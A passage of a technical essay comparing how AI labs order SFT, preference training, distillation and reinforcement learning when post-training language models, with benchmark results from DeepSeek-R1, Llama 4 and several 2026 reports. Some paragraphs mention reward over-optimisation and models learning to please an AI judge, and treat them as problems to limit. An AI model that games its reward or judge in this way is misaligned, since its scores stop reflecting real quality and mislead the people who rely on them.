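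DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model, not R1-Zero, on this data. The new model scored 71.7% on IFEval and 50.1% on AlpacaEval, far above R1-Zero. It scored 59.0% on AIME, 19 points below R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. But the base model had scored only 15.6% on AIME, so fine-tuning on a few thousand selected and edited answers produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero had made from 5.3 million.

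The first reinforcement learning stage again used verifiable rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this extra reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding scores. Language mixing grew steadily worse without it. After this stage, R1 reached 74.0% on AIME. Its IFEval score barely changed, at 72.0%, and its AlpacaEval score rose to 55.8%.

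DeepSeek then used the resulting model to build a much larger SFT dataset by rejection sampling. It sampled several answers per problem and kept only the correct ones. For some problems without a rule-based check, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, compared the answer with a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's own SFT data.

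DeepSeek fine-tuned the original base model again, making two to three passes over these 800,000 examples. The new model kept none of the parameters from the first reinforcement learning stage, so anything it retained from that stage had to come through the examples. It scored 78.1% on AIME, 4 points above the model that wrote the reasoning data. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem, but there was clearly no large loss. Scores on Aider, a code-editing test, rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, which DeepSeek credits to the added non-reasoning and software engineering data.

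DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, which ran for 1,700 steps. It trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people, and a second reward model, for safety, on answers marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek limited preference training to 400 steps because longer training led to over-optimisation, in which the reward kept rising while results on programming problems fell. If each step still used 512 answers, those 400 steps used about 205,000, roughly as many as the longest PPO stage for Llama 2 and a twenty-sixth as many as R1-Zero's training.

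AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6% over this last stage, and ArenaHard, a similar test with harder requests, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. IFEval rose by 5 points and AIME by less than 2. The two largest gains should be discounted somewhat, because both tests use an AI judge and DeepSeek had labelled the pairs for its helpfulness reward model with ArenaHard's judging prompt. The model may partly have learned to give answers that such a judge scores highly. In late January 2025, the finished model shared first place in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, but that doesn't show how much the last stage contributed.

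R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on two difficult tests, scoring 75.8% against 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.1% against 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics contest. SFT may have removed some useful ways of reasoning, but either of two other differences in training could also explain the result. R1-Zero trained for 101,000 GPU hours and R1 for only 41,000. In the last fifth of its training, R1-Zero could also write answers of up to 65,536 tokens, twice the limit in R1's first reinforcement learning stage.

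### Llama 4: less SFT, on harder examples

Meta similarly found that too much SFT or DPO could restrict exploration during reinforcement learning, but it still began with SFT. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's public statements, describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, which samples fresh answers throughout training, and then light DPO. Meta used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its SFT examples, removed more than half of the easy ones and trained on a harder subset. During reinforcement learning, it alternated between updating the model and filtering the prompts again to keep the medium and hard ones. The final DPO stage dealt with unusual cases.

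The two filters probably help for different reasons. In reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from prompts it always answers correctly. In SFT, training on easy examples still makes the model's answers less varied, so dropping them may preserve variety and loses little knowledge. Meta's experience with Llama 3 is also consistent with this, since results fell when a filter removed too many hard coding prompts.

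DPO can't restrict exploration in a reinforcement learning run that has already finished, so the warning about DPO presumably came from trials in which it ran earlier. Meta's description includes no scores for a heavier SFT stage and no breakdown of the online rewards between preferences and automatic checks. Meta also changed the amount and difficulty of the SFT data together, so a smaller set with the old mix of difficulties might have worked as well, or a larger set of hard examples might have worked better.

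### What comes before and after reinforcement learning in 2026

Reports from 2026 differ widely in which training steps come before and after reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) covers a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) is Meta's report on a model for consumer hardware, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained at Apple to operate phones, computers and websites from screenshots.

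| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Main reinforcement learning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT on thousands of examples | Verifiable rewards | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples, then reinforcement learning with preference rewards near the end |
| Llama 4 | Light SFT on harder examples | Online, on harder prompts | Light DPO |
| Rufus-Air | SFT on 9 million examples | Six stages, mostly with verifiable rewards | RLHF |
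| ZAYA1-8B | SFT on 660 billion tokens | Three stages on puzzles, mathematics and code | Reinforcement learning for chat style, instructions and preferences |
| Muse Glimmer | SFT, then on-policy distillation | Reward models, automatic checks and task success | No further stage listed |
| K2-Horizon 375B | No separate SFT stage | Five specialists, scored by verifiers | Merging of parameters, then SFT |
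| MintAct | Two SFT stages | Four specialists, scored by an AI judge of task success | SFT on the specialists' successful attempts, then joint reinforcement learning |

#### How much SFT to do first

Chang and colleagues disagree with keeping the first stage light, calling SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". They used 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, many with answers written by strong models such as DeepSeek-R1. The examples contained 27 billion tokens that counted towards the loss. The SFT model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.2% for the official GLM-4.5-Air, a chat model from the same base that had been through reinforcement learning.

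The reasoning stage that followed, which used verifiable rewards, raised GPQA Diamond from 68.2% to 73.5%, while AIME 2025 fell from 90.8% to 88.0%. The AIME drop may be noise, since repeated tests of the same SFT checkpoint differed by 4.6 points, but there was no gain. SFT may have already taught nearly everything AIME requires, or it may have made the model's solutions too uniform for reinforcement learning to improve, which is Meta's worry. A run from a checkpoint with less SFT could distinguish these explanations, but Chang and colleagues don't report one.

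The next stage, reinforcement learning on programming problems with tests as the reward, clearly did improve the model at coding, even after a large SFT stage. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, pass@1 rose from 68.6% to 75.9%. Pass@8 rose only from 85.1% to 87.4%, so most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve in eight attempts.

Developers choose the number of passes over the data separately from its size. In Amazon's run, the training loss fell from an average of 0.42 at the end of the first pass to 0.34 by the end of the third, but test scores levelled off during the first. Because lower loss had stopped improving the answers, the team continued from a checkpoint in the second pass. For *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta trained for about one pass on each dataset, partly to preserve entropy. A developer can thus use a broad set of examples without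 repeating it until the model's answers become uniform, though neither report tests how the number of passes affects the later stages.

ZAYA1-8B had by far the largest SFT stage of the models here that trained on demonstrations first, at 660 billion tokens. That is 24 times one pass over Amazon's answer tokens, although the two developers may count tokens differently. Zyphra had also included long worked reasoning in all of the earlier training. It wanted the strongest possible base for reinforcement learning, and a model that uses fewer than a billion parameters per token may have needed this much preparation to succeed often enough during that stage. The benefit of a large SFT stage may well depend on model size. Lambert raised a related doubt in 2026 about whether a recipe centred on reinforcement learning, like DeepSeek's, is useful for models of 7 to 30 billion parameters.

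#### Preference rewards at the end

DeepSeek, Amazon and Zyphra all introduced preference rewards late in training. Chang and colleagues explain the order by how easily a model can exploit each reward. Mathematics and code came first because their checks are hard to exploit, and RLHF came last because a judge of open-ended quality is the easiest to exploit. Their third reinforcement learning stage, on following instructions, used an AI judge for some requirements. They considered this safe because the model already followed instructions fairly well, which left little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious exploitation.

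The final RLHF stage raised the model's win rate in Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The official GLM-4.5-Air still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. Seven stages devoted largely to reasoning, code and tools may have made the model a worse writer, but the team did not measure creative writing after each stage.

Putting RLHF last shortens the time a model spends training against the weakest reward. Chang and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same parameters. This matters when reading test scores. For example, Zyphra's headline comparisons with larger models on mathematics and code used a checkpoint from before the behavioural stage. Washbourne and colleagues describe that stage as light and aimed at style and preferences, so it probably didn't change mathematics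 scores much, but the comparisons don't measure its effect.

This order also means that SFT alone doesn't determine the starting point for RLHF. InstructGPT's model had only imitated demonstrations before preference training, whereas Amazon's had been through six stages of reinforcement learning. After those stages, its likely answers could differ a lot from those of the SFT model. A reward model trained on comparisons between SFT answers might therefore score them inaccurately, as Razin and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest.

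In much of this work, the SFT model no longer serves as the reference model. Zyphra and Apple used no KL penalty, and Amazon set it to zero in its reasoning stage.

#### On-policy distillation before reinforcement learning

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, a much larger model. After SFT, Meta used on-policy distillation with Muse Spark as the teacher, then reinforcement learning with a mixture of preference and verifiable rewards. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that results after reinforcement learning were consistently better with the distillation stage than without it.

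This is one of the few statements in these reports that compare two starting points for the same next stage. The claim is plausible because on-policy distillation corrects the student's own mistakes. But Meta published no figures for the comparison, and the distilled models had received extra training and extra information from a stronger model. A comparison with models given more SFT on Muse Spark's answers, using the same amount of compute, would have been more informative.

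#### SFT after reinforcement learning

The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning before SFT, the reverse of the usual order. Its developers started from a model that had finished mid-training, a stage of ordinary next-token prediction on selected text after the main pretraining. They used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from it, for search, office work, tool use, science, and following instructions or declining to answer. They then merged the specialists' parameters into one model, which took a few minutes and, according to *K2-Horizon*, kept most of each specialist's gains. After testing the merged model, they used SFT to fix its weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats for running agents.

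The SFT stage that made this repair used 330 billion tokens and took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for reinforcement learning. Placing SFT last lets developers choose demonstrations that address problems they have already seen. It also risks overwriting what the model learned from reinforcement learning, especially when the stage is this long.

The developers did not find a single order of training that suited every model size in the family, and they ended training differently for the smaller models. Long agent training had made the 3.7-billion and 7-billion models prone to repeating themselves, so the developers added a short preference stage after SFT, with pairs drawn from the models' own repetitive outputs. The usual mathematics training caused entropy collapse in the 0.9-billion model, so they alternated mathematics with coding instead. They finished training that model with on-policy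 distillation from several teachers in place of SFT.

#### Specialists, then one model

Training specialists separately has become common. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast episode with written notes, traces the practice through several other laboratories. Lambert, who hosts it, and Timbers had worked together on training at the Allen Institute for AI. By their account:

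- DeepSeek-V3.2 trained six specialists by reinforcement learning, used SFT to combine them, and then ran one mixed stage of GRPO. For V4, DeepSeek used more than ten specialists and combined them by on-policy distillation.
- MiMo Flash v2, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, began with SFT, trained about six specialists and then used them as teachers for one student. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra did this twice, with more than ten teachers.
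- Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 trained three specialists from a mid-trained model, combined them through SFT on their reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

Other developers kept to a single sequence of training stages. GLM-5 went from SFT to reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks. Kimi K2.5 went from SFT on text to reinforcement learning on text and images together. OLMo 3 followed the older sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

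One technical reason to train specialists, according to Interconnects, is that a single run on mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Apple's results show only a small conflict of this kind. Gao and colleagues trained one model jointly on phone and desktop tasks, and it scored 66.7% and 48.3% on the two main tests, compared with 67.8% and 49.2% for the specialists on their own tasks. The joint model was better on average across all the navigation tests, including those on websites, although the joint training used no web data. But phone and desktop tasks are closely related, so less similar tasks could interfere more.

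### The two jobs of rejection sampling

The Llama 2 recipe used rejection sampling mainly to improve a model by training it on its own best answers. The newer recipes use it for two other purposes.

The first is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's cold-start examples did this, and their quality and readability mattered more than their number. Apple did something similar with other models' attempts. For web tasks, it had a 32-billion-parameter model make the attempts, used an AI judge to discard the failures, and trained its own models on the remaining 51,700. With the failures removed, the new models learn to imitate successes, which reinforcement learning can then build on.

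The second job is to carry gains from reinforcement learning into a new model. This takes far more data, because any ability that the examples don't cover may be lost. DeepSeek used 600,000 reasoning examples to do this for R1. It also used the full set of 800,000 examples to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by SFT alone. Any model that can process the text can be trained on it, whereas parameters can't be merged across such different networks.

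In both jobs, another model generates the answers, as with the smaller Llama 2 models. The new model therefore isn't limited to answers it could already produce, but it has the usual weakness of imitation. This weakness was probably mild for R1, because the model that generated the reasoning was trained from the same base model.

Filtering can also keep side effects of reinforcement learning out of the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek could discard a correct answer if its reasoning mixed two languages, so the fresh base model never learned from it. But developers can only filter out faults they check for.

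For Muse Glimmer, Meta collected attempts by the teacher, Muse Spark, from several reinforcement learning runs, some of them with preference rewards, and kept those that scored above a threshold. It favoured later checkpoints because the teacher had improved by then. Preference scores aren't comparable between prompts, so a threshold on them may keep mediocre answers to some prompts and discard good answers to others. *Muse Glimmer 30B* doesn't give the threshold or explain how Meta handled this old problem.

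Gao and colleagues published enough scores to estimate how much of a specialist's gain remains after the transfer. They trained four specialists from one SFT model, one for each area, using an AI judge's verdict on task success as the reward. The specialists then attempted the original SFT tasks, and the judge discarded the failures. About 90,000 attempts remained: 37,800 on phones, 21,000 on desktops, 7,000 on websites and 24,000 with software tools. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model on these for one pass, weighting the four areas equally.

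For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of each specialist's gain that the combined model kept varied widely. On phone tasks, the SFT model scored 63.8%, the specialist 67.8% and the combined model 68.1%, so the whole gain carried over. The combined model kept about 78% of the gain on websites and about 56% with software tools. It kept almost none on desktop tasks, where the SFT model scored 42.6%, the specialist 49.2% and the combined model 43.1%. The amount of data doesn't explain the desktop result, because there were three times as many desktop attempts as web attempts. Gao and colleagues describe the combined model as matching each specialist, which isn't true for desktop tasks.

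They then ran joint reinforcement learning on phone and desktop tasks. They had also run it directly from the SFT model, without the rejection-sampling stage. Scores on these tasks were practically the same without the stage (66.7% on phones and 48.3% on desktops) as with it (67.0% and 48.9%). In the areas that joint training left out, the model scored higher with the stage, at 74.7% instead of 60.8% on websites and 24.5% instead of 19.8% with software tools.

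In this case, rejection sampling was useful mainly for adding skills that the last stage didn't train. It made almost no difference to the final score in areas that reinforcement learning later trained. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the version with rejection sampling also benefited from the computation spent on four specialists. An AI judged success, so the comparison doesn't show whether gains from a preference reward would transfer in the same way.

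### Why the recipes don't settle cause and effect

As with the earlier chat models, comparing developers can't show whether SFT should be light or heavy. Amazon and Meta used different amounts of SFT, but they also differed in their base models, the sources of their examples, their rewards and the length of their reinforcement learning. Both recipes could be right for the models they produced.

Models without a separate SFT stage may still have seen similar data earlier in training. The largest K2-Horizon model had no such stage before reinforcement learning, but its mid-training covered 1.9 trillion tokens and included instruction following and agent tasks in chat format. R1-Zero had no mid-training stage listed, but its pretraining text contained other chatbots' answers. A developer who followed the advice to skip SFT with a base model trained only on older web text might get much worse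 results than either.

Scores measured between stages show that a model improved after a stage, but not whether the same stage would have worked better earlier or whether another one could have replaced it. Amazon mostly tested each checkpoint on the abilities that the latest stage was meant to improve. After the stage that trained coding agents, the model scored 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. It scored 65.6% at the end of training. The search stage, RLHF or chance could each account for the drop.

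Developers also choose an order of training for organisational reasons. In the Interconnects episode, Lambert attributes the simple three-stage recipes at the Allen Institute for AI partly to the number of people it could organise. Specialist models suit a large company because separate teams can work on them at the same time. A method may therefore spread because it is easier to manage, even if it doesn't produce a better model. The reports describe models that developers chose to release, so they are less likely to include orders that failed.

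A few results come from trying two orders. Chang and colleagues found that training on instructions helped more after the reasoning stage than directly after SFT, and the developers of the smaller K2-Horizon models got a better coding specialist by starting from a model already trained on mathematics. Both comparisons changed the order of reinforcement learning stages, but they did not vary the demonstrations that came first or use a reward learned from human preferences.

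## Experiments on how the starting model changes the result of reinforcement learning

While developing InstructGPT at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues tested how the starting model affects PPO with a preference reward. They started from SFT models trained for one or two epochs on labellers' demonstrations, with pretraining text making up 0%, 10% or 50% of the training data. The choice of starting model made little difference to the final PPO models.

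These starting models may have been too similar. All of them had trained on the demonstrations for at least one pass, and none for the 16 passes used for OpenAI's comparison SFT model. PPO's KL penalty keeps the final model near its starting point, so a large difference between two starting models should have remained after PPO. The test suggests that a developer who already has a reasonable SFT model gains little by adjusting these two settings. It doesn't show the effect of using no demonstrations or a different kind of demonstration.

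Later experiments found that the starting model had much larger effects. The experiments described below all used verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics, and varied the early stages of training far more than OpenAI did. Several also dropped the KL penalty. With so many changes at once, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the reward. The reward may explain part of it, because a starting model that always fails gives GRPO nothing to learn from under a 0/1 reward, while a reward model can still rank its answers.

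### Higher SFT scores, lower final scores

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They ran SFT on mathematics solutions written by stronger models, then GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward based on whether the final answer was correct. Two of their three starting models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, were already chat models, so their results show the effect of an extra SFT stage. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, was a base model.

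When SFT repeated the same examples, Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes, but its score after GRPO stopped rising after two. In one comparison, eight passes took four times as much compute as two and produced a better SFT model, but a visibly worse model after GRPO. The theoretical case against SFT predicts this rise and fall in the score after GRPO.

With the same amount of SFT computation, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO. The single pass that Meta used for Muse Glimmer, partly to preserve entropy, may therefore not always be the best choice. Heavier repetition was harmful. In a test on Llama, a model trained on repeated examples started about 5 points ahead of one trained on varied, unrepeated examples, but finished reinforcement learning about 6 points behind it on MATH-500, a set of competition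 problems.

The length of the examples had a similar effect. Training only on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, but after GRPO these models were often worse than models trained on solutions of varying length. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, so the model learns little from them that reinforcement learning can build on. This fits Meta's decision to remove easy examples from Llama 4's SFT data, though length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

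Qwen3-4B-Base gained least from SFT. Every SFT dataset substantially raised its score before GRPO, but most left it with a worse result after GRPO than it achieved without SFT. Two datasets improved the final result, one containing only the longest solutions and the other combining 10,000 of the longest with 10,000 of the shortest. The combined dataset gave the best final result for this model. Whether SFT hurt the final result therefore depended on the examples used.

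A model with a low score after SFT can even end up better after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues cite *Behavior Injection* (2025), in which Cen and colleagues trained models on hand-designed examples of exploratory behaviour. These models scored lower after SFT but higher after reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues ran GRPO at least four times for each SFT recipe and reported the best result, choosing among several checkpoints. A poor result is therefore unlikely to be due to one unlucky run. But the scores show what a recipe can achieve with some luck, so a developer who does only one run may do worse.

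### Predicting the final score

A single GRPO run in these experiments took up to five days, so a developer would want to choose among SFT models without running GRPO on each. The obvious method is to pick the SFT model with the highest score. For a group of Llama models whose SFT used different numbers of examples and passes, Kang and colleagues found that a linear fit on the SFT scores accounted for 43% of the variation in scores after GRPO (R² = 0.43).

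They found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out examples from the SFT dataset. With enough passes this loss begins to rise, which is a sign of overfitting, and models with a higher loss gained less from GRPO. The other is pass@64. To estimate it, they sampled 256 answers per problem and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $c$ is the number of correct ones. If 4 of 256 answers are correct, the problem contributes 1.6% to pass@1 but 69% to pass@64. Pass@64 therefore gives much more credit for rare successes, which GRPO can make common.

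The table shows how closely each measurement's ranking of the SFT models matched their ranking by final score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical.

| What varied | Model | SFT pass@1 | Held-out loss | SFT pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama, 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral, 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
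| Choice of examples | Llama, 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral, 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no entries for loss because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Chen and colleagues' work on coverage showed that even within one dataset, a low loss doesn't guarantee a good starting model. A rising held-out loss is still a useful warning, and measuring it takes almost no compute, whereas pass@64 requires at least 64 answers per problem.

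These correlations are less secure than the size of the project suggests, because each rests on only 10 to 17 SFT models. When Kang and colleagues fitted a line to some of the Mistral models from the first comparison and used it to predict the others, the R² was 0.79 for the loss and 0.57 for pass@64. Both figures varied widely depending on which models were used to fit the line, but they were still better than the 0.29 for pass@1. The safest use of these measurements is to rule out SFT models that look clearly worse than the rest.

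### Changing the SFT loss

Kang and colleagues changed the data and the number of passes, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the loss in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. They compared many versions of SFT on automatically generated logic puzzles and followed each with the same GRPO run, using a verifiable reward. The ranking of the methods after GRPO differed considerably from their ranking after SFT. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version that trained only on tokens to which the model already gave a fairly high probability scored highest after SFT but lowest after GRPO.

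Zhang and colleagues attribute such reversals to a mismatch between the two stages. SFT trains the student to continue text written by a teacher model, while reinforcement learning trains it to continue its own. If an SFT example includes a step from which the teacher can reach the answer but the student can't, learning that step only leads the student into reasoning it can't complete.

Their method, PEAR, gives such tokens less weight. The weight of token $t$ in an example of $T$ tokens is

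$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_\beta$ is the model that generated the example. The product covers only the tokens after $t$, so it measures how likely the student is to generate the rest of the example, relative to $\pi_\beta$. If two tokens remain, and $\pi_\beta$ gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while the student gives them 0.1 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.02 to 0.72 and the weight is about 0.03. The discount $\gamma$, set to 0.999, reduces the weight of tokens far from the end.

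Products of this kind become extremely large or small over thousands of tokens, so the method allows each later token to lower the weight by at most 8% or raise it by at most 35%. With these limits, the weight in the example is 0.85 instead of 0.03. A long stretch of unlikely text still has a strong effect, since 50 tokens at the lower limit reduce the weight to 0.02.

On mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained four models on about 100,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-8B, then ran GRPO. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

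| Starting model | Ordinary SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 28% | 33% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35% | 41% |

Three of the gains are 4 to 6 points, and the other is 25. The 25-point gain was on a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. After ordinary SFT and GRPO, that model solved only 1% of problems on AIME 2024. Ordinary SFT had probably damaged it, and much of PEAR's advantage there may come from avoiding that damage. For a model without such earlier training, about 5 points is a better estimate of PEAR's gain.

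PEAR's emphasis on the rest of the answer seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token only by its own probability ratio, the average mathematics score after GRPO was lower than with ordinary SFT for three of four model sizes. PEAR scored higher than ordinary SFT for all four. PEAR also led to smaller changes in the model's parameters during GRPO, which fits the idea that the model needed less correction during reinforcement learning.

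The benefit extended beyond reasoning problems. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 58% after PEAR and GRPO, compared with 37% after ordinary SFT and GRPO. Zhang and colleagues did not test PEAR with a reward model trained on preferences, but it could apply there too, since the mismatch between the teacher's text and the student's exists whatever the reward.

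### On-policy distillation as preparation

On-policy distillation addresses the same mismatch more directly, because the student trains on its own answers. Meta gave no figures for how much this stage helped Muse Glimmer, but three studies from September 2026 compare on-policy distillation with SFT as preparation for reinforcement learning.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, used Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. They prepared one copy with SFT on correct teacher solutions and another with distillation, using 100,000 mathematics prompts, and left a third copy unchanged. They call the third copy the base, but it appears to be Alibaba's finished chat model, not a model trained only to predict text. All three then went through GRPO with a check of the final answer. The scores are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks:

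| Preparation | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48% | 51.90% | 15.42 |
| SFT | 37.75% | 47.48% | 9.73 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.02% | 59.18% | 22.16 |

The three models scored within 1.3 points of one another before GRPO and nearly 12 points apart after it. The SFT model went from the best score to the worst. The distilled model had the highest final score on all eight benchmarks.

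Dong and colleagues appear to have done only one run of each kind. They also stopped GRPO when it became unstable, so the runs may have had different lengths. On OlympiadBench, GRPO lowered the scores of the unprepared and SFT models by about 2 points and raised the distilled model's by 11. Distillation might therefore help partly by keeping GRPO stable for longer. That would still be an advantage, but better GRPO settings might provide the same stability with less work.

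Dong and colleagues found smaller differences in a second experiment, on 8-billion-parameter models that can process images. After GRPO, the average scores over 20 benchmarks were 61.68% for the model with no preparation, 61.33% for the one prepared with SFT and 63.02% for the one prepared with distillation. Most of the training problems were mathematical, but the benchmarks also covered charts, documents and general questions about images.

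Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, started from a true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. They trained several checkpoints from an SFT run and several from a distillation run for 260 steps each, using GRPO with a verifiable reward. The two groups began GRPO with similar scores, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the SFT group finished between 33.4% and 36.8% and the distillation group between 38.5% and 43.1%. The SFT group had stopped improving by about step 100, while the distillation group was still improving at the end, so a comparison that ended early would have missed most of the difference.

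Two smaller students also finished GRPO with higher scores after distillation than after SFT. Qwen3-1.7B-Base finished between 26.7% and 27.5% with distillation and between 23.1% and 25.7% with SFT. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the ranges were 20.1% to 21.5% and 18.7% to 19.6%. Both distilled models also began GRPO with higher scores, so the final scores are weaker evidence of how well each model learned from GRPO.

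These ranges all come from different checkpoints of the same preparation runs, so they don't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. The SFT stage may also have trained the model too weakly, because its learning rate was a tenth of the one Acikgoz and colleagues used for SFT elsewhere in the paper.

The main comparison has no run without preparation, but the paper includes a similar experiment. GRPO applied directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, training on a different set of mathematics problems, reached 38.5%. That is above every result in the SFT group and level with the lowest in the distillation group. This is only weak evidence that SFT made the final model worse, because the training problems differed, but it agrees with Kang and colleagues' results on the same base model.

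Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, tested tasks that take many steps. Their student, Qwen3-4B, learned to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld and science tasks in ScienceWorld, which are both text-based simulations. The reward was automatic: success or failure for household tasks, with partial credit for science tasks. Every model trained for 100 steps in total, and Qwen3-32B was the teacher. The scores are for unfamiliar tasks:

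| First 40 steps | Last 60 steps | Household tasks | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | GRPO | 96.7% | 68.2% |
| SFT | GRPO | 80.3% | 61.9% |
| GRPO on the preparation tasks | GRPO | 76.5% | 59.6% |
| GRPO | GRPO | 86.6% | 61.2% |

The runs in the last two rows both used 100 GRPO steps and apparently differ only in how Qiao and colleagues divided the tasks between them. Their scores on household tasks are still 10 points apart, so SFT's 6-point deficit against uninterrupted GRPO is weak evidence of a real difference. Distillation's 10-point lead on those tasks is also less certain than it looks, although distillation led on the science tasks too.

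SFT and distillation can also work together. Acikgoz and colleagues ran SFT for 150 steps before distilling, which raised the best score during distillation from 33.6% to 35.4%. More SFT did not raise it further. When they ran GRPO before distillation, the student's score fell from 38.5% to 28.4% during distillation. In these experiments, distillation worked better before reinforcement learning than after it, at least with a teacher only slightly better than the student.

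### Which explanation fits the results

Dong and colleagues measured several properties of their models before GRPO, which lets us test the main explanations. In the table, distance from the teacher is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. The entropy figures cover only words that often mark a step in reasoning, such as "therefore" and "alternatively".

| Starting model | Pass@64 | Distance from teacher | Entropy | Score after GRPO |
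|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, distilled | 80.0% | 0.0147 | 1.05 | 59.2% |
| Text, unprepared | 80.4% | 0.0170 | 0.97 | 51.9% |
| Text, SFT | 77.7% | 0.0172 | 0.24 | 47.5% |
| Images, distilled with forward KL | 92.7% | 0.0623 | 0.95 | 64.9% |
| Images, distilled with reverse KL | 92.7% | 0.0643 | 0.63 | 63.0% |
| Images, unprepared | 91.4% | 0.0773 | 0.62 | 61.7% |
| Images, SFT | 90.2% | 0.0721 | 0.21 | 61.3% |

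The two distilled image models differ in the direction of the KL divergence that training minimised. Dong et al. and Acikgoz et al. used reverse KL in their main comparisons with SFT. Reverse KL penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, while forward KL penalises it for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. If the teacher gives two continuations equal probability and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64, so forward KL pushes harder to raise the probability of the second continuation. The reverse-KL model scored half a point higher than the forward-KL model before GRPO and nearly 2 points lower after it.

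#### Pass@k

Pass@64 does not fully explain these results. The unprepared and distilled text models had almost the same pass@1 and pass@64, yet finished 7 points apart. Zhang and colleagues also found that pass@k with a large k did not always rank their SFT methods correctly. Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 predicted well when all the candidates came from ordinary SFT. It may therefore be more useful for comparing different amounts or kinds of SFT data than for comparing SFT with other methods.

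The SFT text model's results fit the argument that imitation removes useful answers. SFT raised its pass@1 on a sample of training problems from 18% to 29% but lowered its pass@64 from 80% to 78%, and the model ended with the worst final score.

#### The chance of an early success

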